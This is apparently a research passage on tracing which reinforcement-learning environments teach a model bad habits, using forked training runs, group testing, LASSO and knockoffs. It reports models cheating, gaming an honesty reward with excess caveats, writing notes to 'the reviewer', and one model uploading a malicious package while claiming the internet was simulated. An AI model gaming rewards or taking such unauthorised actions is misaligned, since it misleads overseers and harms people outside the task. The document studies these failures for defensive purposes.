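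Changing the mix of environments can also change when cheating starts. Deng and colleagues reordered a fixed set of tasks and found orders in which training ran 96.6% longer before cheating became dominant. Removing a group of harmless environments changes the order and frequency of the remaining tasks, so it could delay cheating until after the branch ends. The developer would then see no cheating in the branch and wrongly blame the removed environments. Running a placebo branch or a longer branch gives some protection against this mistake.

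The last check is the all-suspects-out control, which trains from the same checkpoint on only the trusted set to measure f_b(∅). If the score was already high at the fork and stays high, the fork is too late. If the score was low at the fork but rises during the control run, earlier training may have prepared the model so thoroughly that even the trusted set brings out the behaviour. In either case, the developer should try an earlier checkpoint.

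### Anthropic's rollback and the Mythos 5 fork

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of the Mythos Preview run and started a branch with changed environments to repair the model. It did this partly because of the notes to "the reviewer" and partly because the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats.

This makes sense as a repair, but it is weak evidence about causes. Anthropic doesn't mention running a branch from the same checkpoint with the environments unchanged, which would have shown whether the habits returned. A single continuation with several changes also can't separate their effects. The content of the notes was probably a better clue, since only some environments' prompts mentioned a reviewer.

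Anthropic came closer to a controlled comparison with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, when it trained two versions. It trained the first on a few early alignment environments, built to teach the model to respect boundaries. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned reward only by accepting failure without trying to get around it. Anthropic left these environments out of the second version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but Anthropic judged the difference to be "within the run-to-run variance we had seen in the past". Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

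Mythos 5 later uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a misconfigured security exercise, while maintaining that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the alignment environments was a mistake. It thinks the removal probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, and it no longer believes the environments were particularly responsible for laziness.

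The comparison had three weaknesses that a search for poisoned environments would share. First, one run of each version can't show whether a difference within the normal variation between runs is real (repeated runs are covered later). Second, version two also added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so even a large regression would have had two possible causes. Third, Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely at the time, so its evaluations may have missed much of the harm.

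A follow-up experiment used a proper fork. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5, trained a branch from it with a broader set of alignment environments, and compared this branch with the released model, which had continued from the same checkpoint. The approximate scores for biased reasoning were:

| Model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at the fork point | 5.2 | 6 |
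| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

These numbers are useful because both branches start from the same checkpoint. The new branch's drop of 2.4 points from the fork point overstates the effect of the added environments, because the released model improved by 1.1 points without them. The best estimate of their effect is the difference between the two branches, about 1.3 points. The experiment with 80 hackable environments in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* had no second branch to compare against.

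Even the 1.3 points could partly be chance. In the Mythos 5 experiment, Anthropic repeated the evaluation, using 12 seeds for the tool that ran the test scenarios, but describes no repeated training. Repeating the evaluation gives a better estimate of how one trained model behaves, without showing how much a second model trained on the same environments would differ.

The score at the fork point shows that biased reasoning was already common, so the branches test whether alignment environments can reduce it. If the biased reasoning came from reinforcement learning, finding its source would require forking from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic looked for a root cause and found no definitive one.

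### How well short branches predict full runs

A branch may have to stop well before the original run ended, and its result may differ from that of a full-length run. Most of the evidence on this comes from choosing data for pretraining and mid-training, where developers routinely use short runs.

Studies that evaluate data sources seldom rely on short runs alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) screened individual sources with runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens, then combined the promising ones in runs of 100 billion tokens, partly to see how they behaved together and partly to see the effect of longer training. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) used six run lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, to measure how a source's value changed with the amount of training. A search for poisoned environments could likewise score each branch at several steps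 and confirm the final list of suspect environments in a full-length run.

Giving the suspect environments a larger share of the data in a leave-in branch might also reveal their effects sooner. In the short trials described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), half of the data came from the new source under test. However, a larger share could make an environment test positive even if it would do no harm at its usual share of one part in a thousand.

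Using a smaller model as a stand-in is riskier. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset and found that slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which version looked better. At a very low learning rate, their rankings of 23 datasets agreed closely with those from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model (rank correlation above 0.95). They explain that the effect of a small update depends mainly on whether the training gradient points in a helpful direction, while in larger updates the curvature of the loss can outweigh this. A branch of the original model can keep both the original size and the original learning rate. Lowering the learning rate would probably be a mistake in this kind of search, because the model has to find a shortcut by chance and then be rewarded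 for it repeatedly, which might not happen before the branch ends if the updates are tiny.

The best evidence from reinforcement learning itself is about skill. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with the curve

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far, R_0 the starting pass rate, A the eventual ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. But Khatri and colleagues generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because they made the curves less stable, and some training methods that led early on fell behind later.

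If a bad habit follows a similar curve, a branch that ends too soon will reveal almost nothing about it. With B = 2, only 1% of the eventual rise has appeared at a tenth of C_mid, and 20% at half of C_mid. On 100 test prompts, 1% of the eventual rise is at most one extra bad answer, which a harmless environment could easily produce by chance. Two environments with very different ceilings could also look identical early on if the more harmful one had a later midpoint. A negative leave-in test on a short branch is therefore weak evidence that the suspects are harmless.

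A positive result is better evidence that an environment can teach the behaviour, but the measured size of the effect may be misleading. In the OLMo experiment, measuring the effect of the earliest documents soon after the model trained on them would have overstated their final effect about fivefold. An environment that briefly increases cheating on a short branch might have little effect by the end of a full run.

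Small changes in the training mix may have no detectable effect on a branch of any practical length. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared a fixed mixture of maths, logic and science prompts with three methods of adjusting the proportions during reinforcement learning, starting from the same checkpoint and using 12 matched seeds. Average scores were 0.16 to 0.61 points higher with the three methods than with the fixed mixture, but every confidence interval included zero. A search that ran each branch only once would miss a poisoned environment whose effect on the behaviour score was that small relative to the noise.

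## How few culprits make logarithmic search possible

The number of test runs in a search depends mainly on how many culprits there are. To see how, suppose that no test run ever gives a wrong answer and that a test is positive exactly when the mix contains at least one culprit. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, a survey with a second edition from May 2026, treat this as the standard model of the subject. It is also known as the OR model. Let u_i be 1 if environment i is a culprit and 0 if it is harmless. A test run on a set S of suspects then has the result

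y(S) = OR of u_i over all i in S,

which is 1 if any of the u_i is 1, and 0 otherwise. One culprit in the mix gives the same result as ten. Real training runs are noisy, and some culprits may act only in combination, so the numbers below are the best that a search could hope for.

### The counting bound

T test runs produce a sequence of T yes-or-no answers, and there are 2^T possible sequences. If k of the N suspects are culprits, the number of possible sets of culprits is "N choose k", written C(N, k). If two of these sets would produce the same sequence of answers, the developer can't tell them apart. To be sure of finding the right set, the developer therefore needs 2^T to be at least C(N, k), or

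T ≥ log2 C(N, k).

For 4,096 suspects and three culprits, C(N, k) is 11,444,858,880 and its base-2 logarithm is about 33.4, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than 34 runs. Testing every environment separately would take 4,096 runs. The bound is roughly k log2(N/k) plus a small multiple of k, so it grows much faster with the number of culprits than with the number of suspects. Doubling the pool to 8,192 raises the minimum from 34 runs to 37, while doubling the culprits to six raises it to 63.

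Stopping even a few runs short of the bound sharply limits the chance of finding every culprit. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that if every set of k culprits is equally likely, the chance of identifying the whole set in T tests is at most 2^T / C(N, k). With 30 runs instead of 34, that limit is 9.4%. An earlier bound, T / log2 C(N, k), would have allowed 90%. A search that stops early may still find one or two of the three culprits.

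The bound assumes that each run gives only a yes or a no. If the behaviour score reliably showed how many of the three culprits were in the mix, each run would have four possible results, and the same argument would lower the bound to 17 runs. Reducing the score to positive or negative discards that information, though a noisy score may contain little of it.

### Halving, once and repeatedly

When exactly one of N suspects is the culprit, halving the list with each run finds it in log2 N runs, rounded up, which is 12 runs for 4,096 suspects. *Group Testing with Pools of Fixed Size* (2014) gives a short proof that halving takes this many runs and that no method can guarantee fewer.

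If there are several culprits, the developer can repeat the search, as in the earlier example with eight environments, removing each culprit once it is found and then testing everything that remains. Environments cleared along the way can join the trusted set and serve as good replacements, because they come from the same pool.

Sobel and Groll introduced recursive splitting of this kind in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample* (1959), which extended group testing from blood samples to industrial inspection. For three culprits among 4,096 suspects, repeated halving takes at most 36 runs, or 39 if the developer doesn't know how many culprits there are and has to check after each discovery whether any are left.

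That is already close to the minimum of 34, but the method becomes wasteful as the number of culprits grows. Baldassini and colleagues point out that every round begins by testing large sets that almost certainly contain a culprit. With only three culprits, a random half of the pool has a seven-in-eight chance of containing at least one.

### How many suspects to keep in a run

If a test is positive with probability p, it gives on average

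h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits of information about which environments are culprits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half, so the most informative test is one the developer expects to be positive about half the time.

Suppose each suspect stays in the mix with probability f. The test is negative only if all k culprits happen to be left out, which has probability (1 − f)^k. Setting this to one half gives

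f = 1 − 2^(−1/k).

The best share of suspects to keep is half with one culprit, 29% with two, 21% with three, and under 7% with ten. For three culprits among 4,096 suspects, a good first run would contain about 845 suspects, with trusted environments in the remaining places. The next table shows the effect of keeping other shares when there are three culprits.

| Suspects kept in the mix | Chance of a positive test | Information in bits |
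|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9999% | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.54 |
| 21% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.19 |

Leaving out a small group therefore gives the developer almost no information. If a run omits 1% of the pool (41 environments), the test can be negative only if all three culprits are among those 41, and the chance of that is about one in a million. Keeping too few suspects is a much smaller mistake, because a run that keeps only 1% is about 9,000 times as informative as one that omits 1%.

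Removing a few environments to see whether the problem goes away makes sense when the developer already has strong reasons to suspect them, because a negative test is then reasonably likely.

### Hwang's generalised binary splitting

In 1972 Frank Hwang published an algorithm that applies this rule throughout the search. It tests groups small enough to be positive about half the time, and halves a group only after a positive test. If n suspects and k culprits remain, the group size is the largest power of two that does not exceed (n − k + 1)/k. In pseudocode:

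```
find_culprits(pool, k):
    culprits = empty list
    while k > 0:
        n = number of environments in pool
        if n <= 2k - 2:
            test each one separately, add any culprits, and stop
        a = floor(log2((n - k + 1) / k))
        group = first 2^a environments in pool
        if test(group) is negative:
            remove group from pool
        else:
            while group has more than one environment:
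                half = first half of group
                if test(half) is positive:
                    group = half
                else:
                    remove half from pool
                    group = other half
            move the environment left in group from pool to culprits
            k = k - 1
    return culprits
```

Suppose that 24 environments include three culprits, numbers 6, 15 and 20. The search goes as follows.

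| Group | Result | Runs within the group | What the developer learns | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | negative | none | 1–4 are harmless | 1 |
| 5–8 | positive | 5–6 positive, 5 negative | 6 is a culprit, 5 is harmless | 4 |
| 7–14 | negative | none | 7–14 are harmless | 5 |
| 15–18 | positive | 15–16 positive, 15 positive | 15 is a culprit | 8 |
| 16–23 | positive | 16–19 negative, 20–21 positive, 20 positive | 20 is a culprit | 12 |

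After finding culprit 6, the developer still knows nothing about environments 7 and 8, so both return to the pool and join the next group. The group size then rises from four to eight because culprits make up a smaller share of the remaining environments.

*An Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Competitive Group Testing* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the worst case of Hwang's algorithm as log2 C(N, k), rounded up, plus k − 1 runs. That is 13 runs for the example above and 36 for three culprits among 4,096 suspects. For three culprits, this is no better than repeated halving with k known, so repeated halving is adequate when there are few culprits. With 40 culprits, Hwang's algorithm needs at most 360 runs and repeated halving up to 480.

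Later work has found little to improve. Aldridge and colleagues report that Allemann reduced the excess over the counting bound from about k tests to about a quarter of k, plus smaller terms. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) still uses Hwang's algorithm as a component. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (2026) considers tests that are positive only if a group contains at least γ defective items, and lets the tester choose γ for each test. A developer could imitate this by raising the threshold on the behaviour score, if more culprits gave a higher score. The paper studies only fixed designs, on the grounds that existing adaptive methods already match the counting bound for large problems, leaving little to gain.

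### When the number of culprits is unknown

Hwang's algorithm uses the number of culprits, k, to choose the group size. A developer will rarely know k in advance, but an upper limit works almost as well. Among 4,096 environments, there are only 0.07% more possible sets of at most three culprits than of exactly three, so the uncertainty hardly changes the counting bound. If the limit is much too high, the groups will be too small and the developer will waste runs on negative tests. If it is too low, the search will stop before finding every culprit, but the developer will discover the mistake in a final run that leaves out the known culprits.

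The developer can also estimate k before the search by testing a random half of the suspects, then a random quarter, then an eighth, and so on until a test is negative. With three culprits, the first negative will probably come within the first few runs, and with a hundred it will probably take five or more. For a better estimate, the developer can repeat tests at one size. If runs that each keep a random 21% of the suspects are positive about half the time, there are probably about three culprits, and if nearly all are positive there are many more. Aldridge and colleagues describe an adaptive method that estimates k to within a chosen percentage, using an average number of tests that grows only as log log k.

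Another approach adjusts the group size during the search. The "zig-zag" methods that Wu and colleagues describe use group sizes of 1, 2, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. After a negative test, the tester moves up one size. After a positive test, the tester finds one defective item in the group and then moves down one size. One version starts at the largest size, testing the whole pool. This suits a search over environments because the all-suspects-in control is already that first test. Another version starts with a single item and, after six negative tests in a row, tests everything that is left.

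Wu and colleagues combined the two versions into a method that needs at most 1.431 times the best possible number of tests for known k, plus a constant. The simpler methods have the following guarantees for a pool of 4,096.

| Culprits | Counting bound | Hwang, k known | Repeated halving, k unknown | Zig-zag from the whole pool, k unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 | 34 | 36 | 39 | 48 |
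| 40 | 321 | 360 | 520 | 404 |
| 410 | 1,917 | 2,326 | 5,330 | 2,520 |

If the developer expects only a handful of culprits, repeated halving is the best choice and also the easiest to carry out. With 410 culprits, a tenth of the pool, it could take more runs than testing all 4,096 environments separately. All three methods choose each group after seeing earlier results, so most runs must happen one after another. At two days per run, 36 runs would take more than ten weeks, which is the main reason to consider fixed designs.

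### How common culprits can be

If culprits make up a constant share p of the pool, the number of runs grows in proportion to its size, and group testing saves only a constant factor. When each environment is a culprit independently with probability p, the counting bound becomes h(p) runs per environment.

The original wartime scheme for blood tests shows how quickly the savings shrink. With groups of n people, Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, put the expected number of tests per person at

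1/n + 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The first term is each person's share of the group test, and the rest is the probability that the group tests positive and the person needs an individual test. At a prevalence of 1%, the best group size is 11, which gives 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.20 tests per person. For 4,096 environments, this comes to about 800 runs, compared with a counting bound of 331. However, Dorfman's scheme needs only two rounds, and the runs within each round can go in parallel.

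The table below compares the cost of Dorfman's scheme with the counting bound at higher prevalences.

| Share of culprits | Dorfman's best group size | Tests per item, Dorfman | Tests per item, counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Dorfman wrote that pooling is worthwhile only if prevalence is low and testing a group is easier than testing its members separately. Environments easily meet the second condition, since a run with trusted replacements takes about the same amount of compute whether it contains one suspect or a thousand. Dorfman also noted that the syphilis test gave positive results even for greatly diluted samples. This matters less for test runs, because each suspect keeps its original share of the training however many others are in the mix. Whether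 prevalence is low remains in doubt.

At 10% prevalence, even an excellent adaptive method can do little better than halve the number of tests that individual testing needs. *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (Aldridge, 2019) analyses a method similar to Hwang's. It tests m items together, and if the test is positive it halves the group until it finds the first defective item, then returns the unclassified items to the pool. With groups of eight, each pass takes on average 1 + 3(1 − 0.9^8) = 2.71 tests and classifies (1 − 0.9^8)/0.1 = 5.70 items, or 0.476 tests per item. The lower bound is 0.469. For 1,000 environments that means roughly 476 runs instead of 1,000, still far more than a logarithmic search would need.

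Above a prevalence of about 38%, grouping does not help at all. To see where this number comes from, consider testing items in pairs, and let q = 1 − p be the chance that an item is harmless. If the pair is negative, one test has settled two items. If it is positive, the tester tests the first item separately. When the first item turns out to be harmless, the second must be defective, and when the first is defective, the second goes back into the pool. On average this takes 2 − q² tests and settles 1 + q items, so it beats individual testing only if

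2 − q² < 1 + q,

which means that p must be below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Peter Ungar proved in 1960 that above this value no procedure of any kind uses fewer tests on average than testing every item separately.

Malinovsky and Skorniakov (2025) explain in *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure* that the best procedure below the cutoff is still unknown in general. Between about 29% and 38% prevalence, testing in pairs is the best of the "nested" procedures, which must follow a positive test with a test on part of the same group. Malinovsky and Skorniakov extended this result to items with different known probabilities of being defective, when the procedure must take them in order from least to most likely. The gain in this range is small, though, since testing in pairs still requires 0.89 tests per item at 30% prevalence.

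The cutoff is slightly lower for the worst case than for the average. According to Aldridge and colleagues, group testing can beat individual testing in the worst case whenever fewer than a third of the items are defective. Riccio and Colbourn proved that it cannot above 36.9%. Whether it can between those two values is still an open question.

### Flawed environments and culprits

The number of runs needed depends on how many environments cause the behaviour in question, which may be far fewer than the number flagged. Anthropic's figure for flagged environments is over 10%, and 10% of a pool of 1,000 is 100. If all 100 caused the behaviour, finding them would require at least 465 runs, but if only five did, Hwang's algorithm would need at most 47.

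The smaller number is probably right for a narrow behaviour, because a flawed environment has to meet three conditions to be a culprit. First, the flaw has to reward the behaviour. An environment that leaks its reference answer teaches a model to look for answers, but does not reward writing notes to a reviewer. Second, the model has to discover the flaw during training. Third, the environment has to raise the behaviour score above the threshold on its own. Many flawed environments will probably fail at least one of these conditions for any given behaviour, though no published data show how many.

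A broad behaviour such as cheating in general might have nearly as many culprits as there are exploitable environments. The developer can partly control this number by choosing what the behaviour score counts. A score that counts only edits to test files will usually have fewer culprits than one that counts every kind of cheating, and finding them will take fewer runs, but the search will leave the causes of other kinds of cheating in place.

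A few preliminary runs can show whether a logarithmic search is worth starting. Suppose the developer trains three models, each on the trusted set plus a different random sample of 20 of the 1,000 suspects. Each test has about a 10% chance of being positive if there are five culprits and about an 88% chance if there are 100. Three positive results would be strong evidence that the culprits are too common for a logarithmic search.

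In that case, treating each production pipeline as a single suspect may help. Suppose the 1,000 environments came from 40 pipelines, and faults in two pipelines produced all 100 culprits. Hwang's algorithm would find both pipelines in at most 11 runs. The developer could then repair them without learning which of their environments had taught the behaviour.

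## Testing many random subsets in parallel

Repeated halving uses little compute because it needs few runs, but the developer has to wait through many rounds. In a fixed design, the developer chooses every subset before the first run starts. If each run takes two days and there is enough hardware to train all the models at once, the search takes two days whether it has 50 runs or 500. A fixed design needs more runs than halving, because the developer can't use the results of one run to choose the subset for another.

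### Reading a test matrix

A test matrix describes a fixed design, with one row for each run and one column for each suspect. A 1 means the suspect is in the mix, and a 0 means a trusted environment replaces it. The matrix below is a worked example from Aldridge and colleagues, with their seven items relabelled as environments.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
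| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |

If the tests are always correct and each culprit causes the effect on its own, a negative test clears every environment in it. Run 1 clears A, C and F, and run 3 also clears E, which leaves B, D and G. Runs 4 and 5 were positive, and the only uncleared environment is B in run 4 and D in run 5, so both must be culprits. G may or may not be one, because it appears only in run 2, where B and D already explain the positive result. A run with G alone would show whether it is a culprit.

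For a large pool, the developer can fill the matrix at random. Suppose three of 4,096 suspects are culprits and each run keeps each suspect with probability one quarter. A run clears a particular harmless suspect if it includes that suspect and leaves out all three culprits, which has probability 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 0.105. After T runs, the expected number of harmless suspects still under suspicion is

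4,093 × (1 − 0.105)^T.

This comes to about nine after 55 runs and about 0.01 after 116. (One quarter is slightly more than the 21% that gives the most information per test. The clearing rule ignores positive tests, and a larger negative test clears more suspects.)

The developer can reduce the number of runs by also using the positive tests, as with B and D above. In simulations with 500 items and ten defectives, Aldridge and colleagues found that this worked considerably better than the clearing rule alone. Results improved further when every item appeared in nearly the same number of tests, instead of assigning items to tests by independent coin flips.

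### The price of certainty

In a random matrix, a harmless suspect may happen to appear only in runs that also contain a culprit. A k-disjunct matrix prevents this when there are at most k culprits. For any k suspects and any other suspect i, it has at least one run that includes i and none of those k. Every harmless suspect then appears in at least one negative test, and any suspect not cleared this way is a culprit. The small matrix above fails this condition even for k = 1, because if B were the only culprit, G would appear only in a positive test.

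A design guaranteed to identify the culprits needs many more runs than one that accepts a small risk of failure. The usual proof that disjunct matrices exist considers a random design and counts the ways it could fail. For 4,096 suspects and three culprits, this proof shows that 283 runs are enough, whereas 116 runs leave a risk of about 1%. The gap widens as k grows. *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices* (2015) gives the known lower bound as growing like (k²/log k) × log N, whereas the counting bound for adaptive searches grows roughly in proportion to k. Shangguan and Ge proved another lower bound, about 0.864(k + 1)² runs or N runs, whichever is smaller. With 4,096 suspects and 68 culprits, a disjunct design therefore needs 4,096 runs, the same as testing every environment separately, while Hwang's adaptive algorithm needs fewer than 600.

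A developer who accepts a small chance of error can use fewer tests. Aldridge and colleagues report that for very large pools, fixed designs can bring the number of tests arbitrarily close to the counting bound if k grows no faster than about N^0.409. For N = 4,096, N^0.409 is about 30, but this is only a rough guide because the result describes the limit of large pools.

### Two rounds

Adapting just once, after the first round of results, gives much of the benefit of an adaptive search. In a two-stage design, the developer runs a random matrix of tests in the first round, then separately tests every suspect that round didn't clear. With 55 runs in the first round, an average of about 12 suspects remain for the second, nine of them harmless. The whole search takes about 67 runs, and in the noiseless model its answer is always correct.

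The table compares designs for three culprits among 4,096 suspects, assuming two days per run and enough hardware for every run in a round.

| Design | Runs | Rounds | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving, k known | up to 36 | up to 36 | 72 |
| Random matrix, then separate tests | about 67 on average | 2 | 4 |
| Random matrix, about 1% risk of error | 116 | 1 | 2 |
| Disjunct matrix | 283 | 1 | 2 |
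| Every suspect separately | 4,096 | 1 | 2 |

The two-stage design looks best for most developers. It uses nearly twice the compute of repeated halving but finishes in about a twentieth of the time. Hardware limits reduce this time savings. A developer who can train only ten models at once needs about eight batches, or 16 days, to complete the 67 runs.

The theory also suggests that a few rounds are enough. *Improved Combinatorial Group Testing Algorithms for Real-World Problem Sizes* gives a two-stage method that stays within a factor of about four of the counting bound, which would be roughly 136 runs here. According to Aldridge and colleagues, four rounds are enough to approach the counting bound with no errors, or two if a small chance of error is acceptable.

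Fixed designs are more sensitive than adaptive ones to a wrong guess about the number of culprits. Compared with a design planned for the correct number, the clearing rule needs about 36% more runs if there are twice as many culprits as the developer assumed, and five times as many runs if there are four times as many culprits. With 12 culprits instead of three, only about 3% of the runs in the example would be negative, so 55 runs would produce one or two negative tests and clear very few environments. It therefore makes sense to use a few runs to estimate k before launching the rest.

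### Overlapping groups in federated learning

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed design to find malicious participants in federated learning, where separate organisations (the clients) each train a copy of a model on their own private data and a central server combines their updates. To protect privacy, the server often sees only the combined update, which hides a malicious client among the honest ones.

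Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four, and the server received one combined model per group. It measured each group's model on 100 validation images, clustered the groups by this result and by a summary of the model's final-layer weights, and counted the groups in the best-performing cluster as negative. An algorithm then estimated from the eight results how likely each client was to be malicious. The algorithm assumed that 5% of tests were wrong, and its performance barely changed when the true error rate was between 1% and 20%.

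In targeted attacks, where malicious clients relabelled one class of image as another, the tests had an error rate of 5.41% on handwritten digits, 9.16% on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 19.53% on images of skin lesions. When the clients scrambled all their labels instead, the rates were 2.29%, 4.58% and 3.91%. The 19.53% rate is high partly because positive tests caused by honest clients counted as errors. The honest clients had very different data, and some of them harmed the shared model. A search over environments could also flag an environment that is sound but unusual.

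The method still blocked most of the harm. With five malicious clients out of 15, the undefended CIFAR-10 model mistook horses for deer 38.4% of the time. One version of the method reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% from removing exactly the malicious clients. However, it also removed honest clients, and overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% for the undefended model. This design could handle about five malicious clients at most. With more, the chance that every group contained one would have exceeded 20%, and the method flags every client when all the tests are positive. In a larger trial with 30 clients in 12 groups of six, the method again did nearly as well as removing exactly the malicious clients, this time against a targeted attack by six of them.

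The main difference from a search over environments is that these tests required almost no additional training. The clients had already computed their updates, and the server only had to add them up in eight combinations, which took about twice the communication of an ordinary round. Reinforcement learning has no such updates to add, because what the model learns from one environment depends on what it has already learned from the others. Each row of the matrix therefore needs its own training run. A developer could instead save each environment's gradient at one checkpoint and add those up, but this would show only the effect of a single step, and a model may need hundreds of steps to discover a shortcut.

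FedGT's error rates do not apply to retraining either. Overlapping groups in FedGT shared identical client updates, but separate training runs use different seeds, so chance may determine whether a run develops the behaviour. A malicious client also made up a quarter of its group, which concentrated its effect, whereas a suspect environment keeps its original share of the training mix, which may be one part in a thousand.

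### From yes or no to scores

Regression uses the behaviour scores themselves instead of reducing each one to positive or negative. It models the behaviour score of run m as

score_m = a + β_1 x_m1 + β_2 x_m2 + … + β_N x_mN + noise,

where x_mi is 1 if environment i was in the mix and 0 if not, and β_i is the estimated effect of that environment. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are unknown coefficients, or 4,097 here. With fewer runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the scores perfectly.

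LASSO, a form of regression that favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, gets around this problem. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × (|β_1| + |β_2| + … + |β_N|).

The second term penalizes every nonzero coefficient. An environment therefore gets a nonzero coefficient only if its presence explains enough of the variation in scores to outweigh the penalty. The developer sets the strength of the penalty through λ.

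A rough calculation shows why the number of runs can grow with log N. Across M random runs, the presence of a harmless environment correlates with the score only by chance, typically by about 1/√M. The largest such correlation among N harmless environments is about √(2 ln N / M). If k equally strong culprits account for all the variation in scores, each has a correlation of about 1/√k. The culprits stand out once 1/√k is the larger number, which means that

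M > 2k ln N.

Finding three poisoned environments among 4,096 takes about 50 runs. If training noise accounts for three quarters of the variation in results, each poisoned environment's correlation with the result halves, and the number of runs needed rises to about 200.

A behaviour score is often a percentage, and effects on percentages are rarely additive, since a model that already cheats 95% of the time can't get much worse. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) handles a similar problem by fitting its regression to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. The paper deletes random sets of passages from a prompt and uses LASSO to find which passages a language model relied on. This needs fewer deletions than there are passages, because the model usually relies on only a few of them.

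### The average marginal effect

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest test of this approach with actual retraining. It used image classifiers and a small text classifier. The first experiment shows why removing one example at a time fails. Lin, Zhang and colleagues added a small red square to 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave those images a label of the attacker's choosing, so that the trained model applied that label to any image with the square. They then trained models on random subsets of the data. Removing up to half of the data had no effect on the poisoned prediction. The attack lost its effectiveness only on subsets containing 10% to 50% of the data, which would include an average of five to 25 poisoned images.

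Lin and colleagues therefore measured each training example's contribution across subsets of many sizes. For a score U, the average marginal effect of example n is

AME_n = average of U(S with n added) − U(S),

where S is a random subset without n. To draw S, they first pick an inclusion probability p from a list such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and then include each other example with probability p. If p can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, the AME equals the Shapley value.

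The AME detects both C and F in the earlier example, where either environment alone could teach the behaviour. Adding C to a random subset has an effect only when F is absent, which happens with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the four values of p above, C's effect is half the full effect, and so is F's.

Estimating every AME separately would require training a huge number of models, but the same set of random subsets can be used to estimate all of them.

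1. For each of M models, draw p from the list and include each training example with probability p.
2. Train a model on that subset and measure its score.
3. In the regression, represent each example by 1/p if it was in the subset and by −1/(1 − p) if it was not, both divided by a constant.
4. Fit the scores with LASSO, choosing λ by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest).

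The unusual coding in step 3 gives every column an average of zero whatever the value of p, so the columns are uncorrelated. Lin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, each regression coefficient then equals the example's AME divided by a known constant. With M models, and M at least k(1 + log(N/k)), the total error of the estimated coefficients is with high probability at most

C × √(k log N / M).

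A fixed level of accuracy therefore requires a number of models proportional to k log N. Halving the error requires four times as many.

The bound assumes that all but k examples have an AME of zero or close to it. It also requires scores within a fixed range and values of p that are not too close to 0 or 1. Effects don't have to add up, because the AME is an average over many different subsets, though strong interactions act like extra noise. The theory doesn't give a usable value for C, so a developer can't calculate in advance how many runs are enough.

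### Guarding against false accusations

LASSO can still give a harmless example a positive coefficient by chance. To control this, Lin and colleagues used a method called knockoffs. For each real column in the regression they added a fake one, drawn at random in the same way but with no influence on which data the model was trained on. Any positive coefficient on a fake column must be due to chance. For each example they computed

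W = max(real coefficient, 0) − max(fake coefficient, 0),

and selected only examples whose W exceeded a threshold t. To choose t, they compared the number of examples with W below −t, where the fake clearly beat the real column, to the number with W above t. The first number estimates how many of the selected examples are false accusations. In most of their experiments they used the strictest setting, which allows no fake to win by as much as t.

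Knockoffs greatly improved precision (the share of selected examples that were poisoned) and slightly reduced recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method selected). In one version of the red-square experiment, precision rose from 76.4% to 97.5% while recall fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. This trade is probably worthwhile for environments, since a fake column requires no extra training runs and repairing a clean environment wastes a reviewer's time.

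### Results on poisoned data

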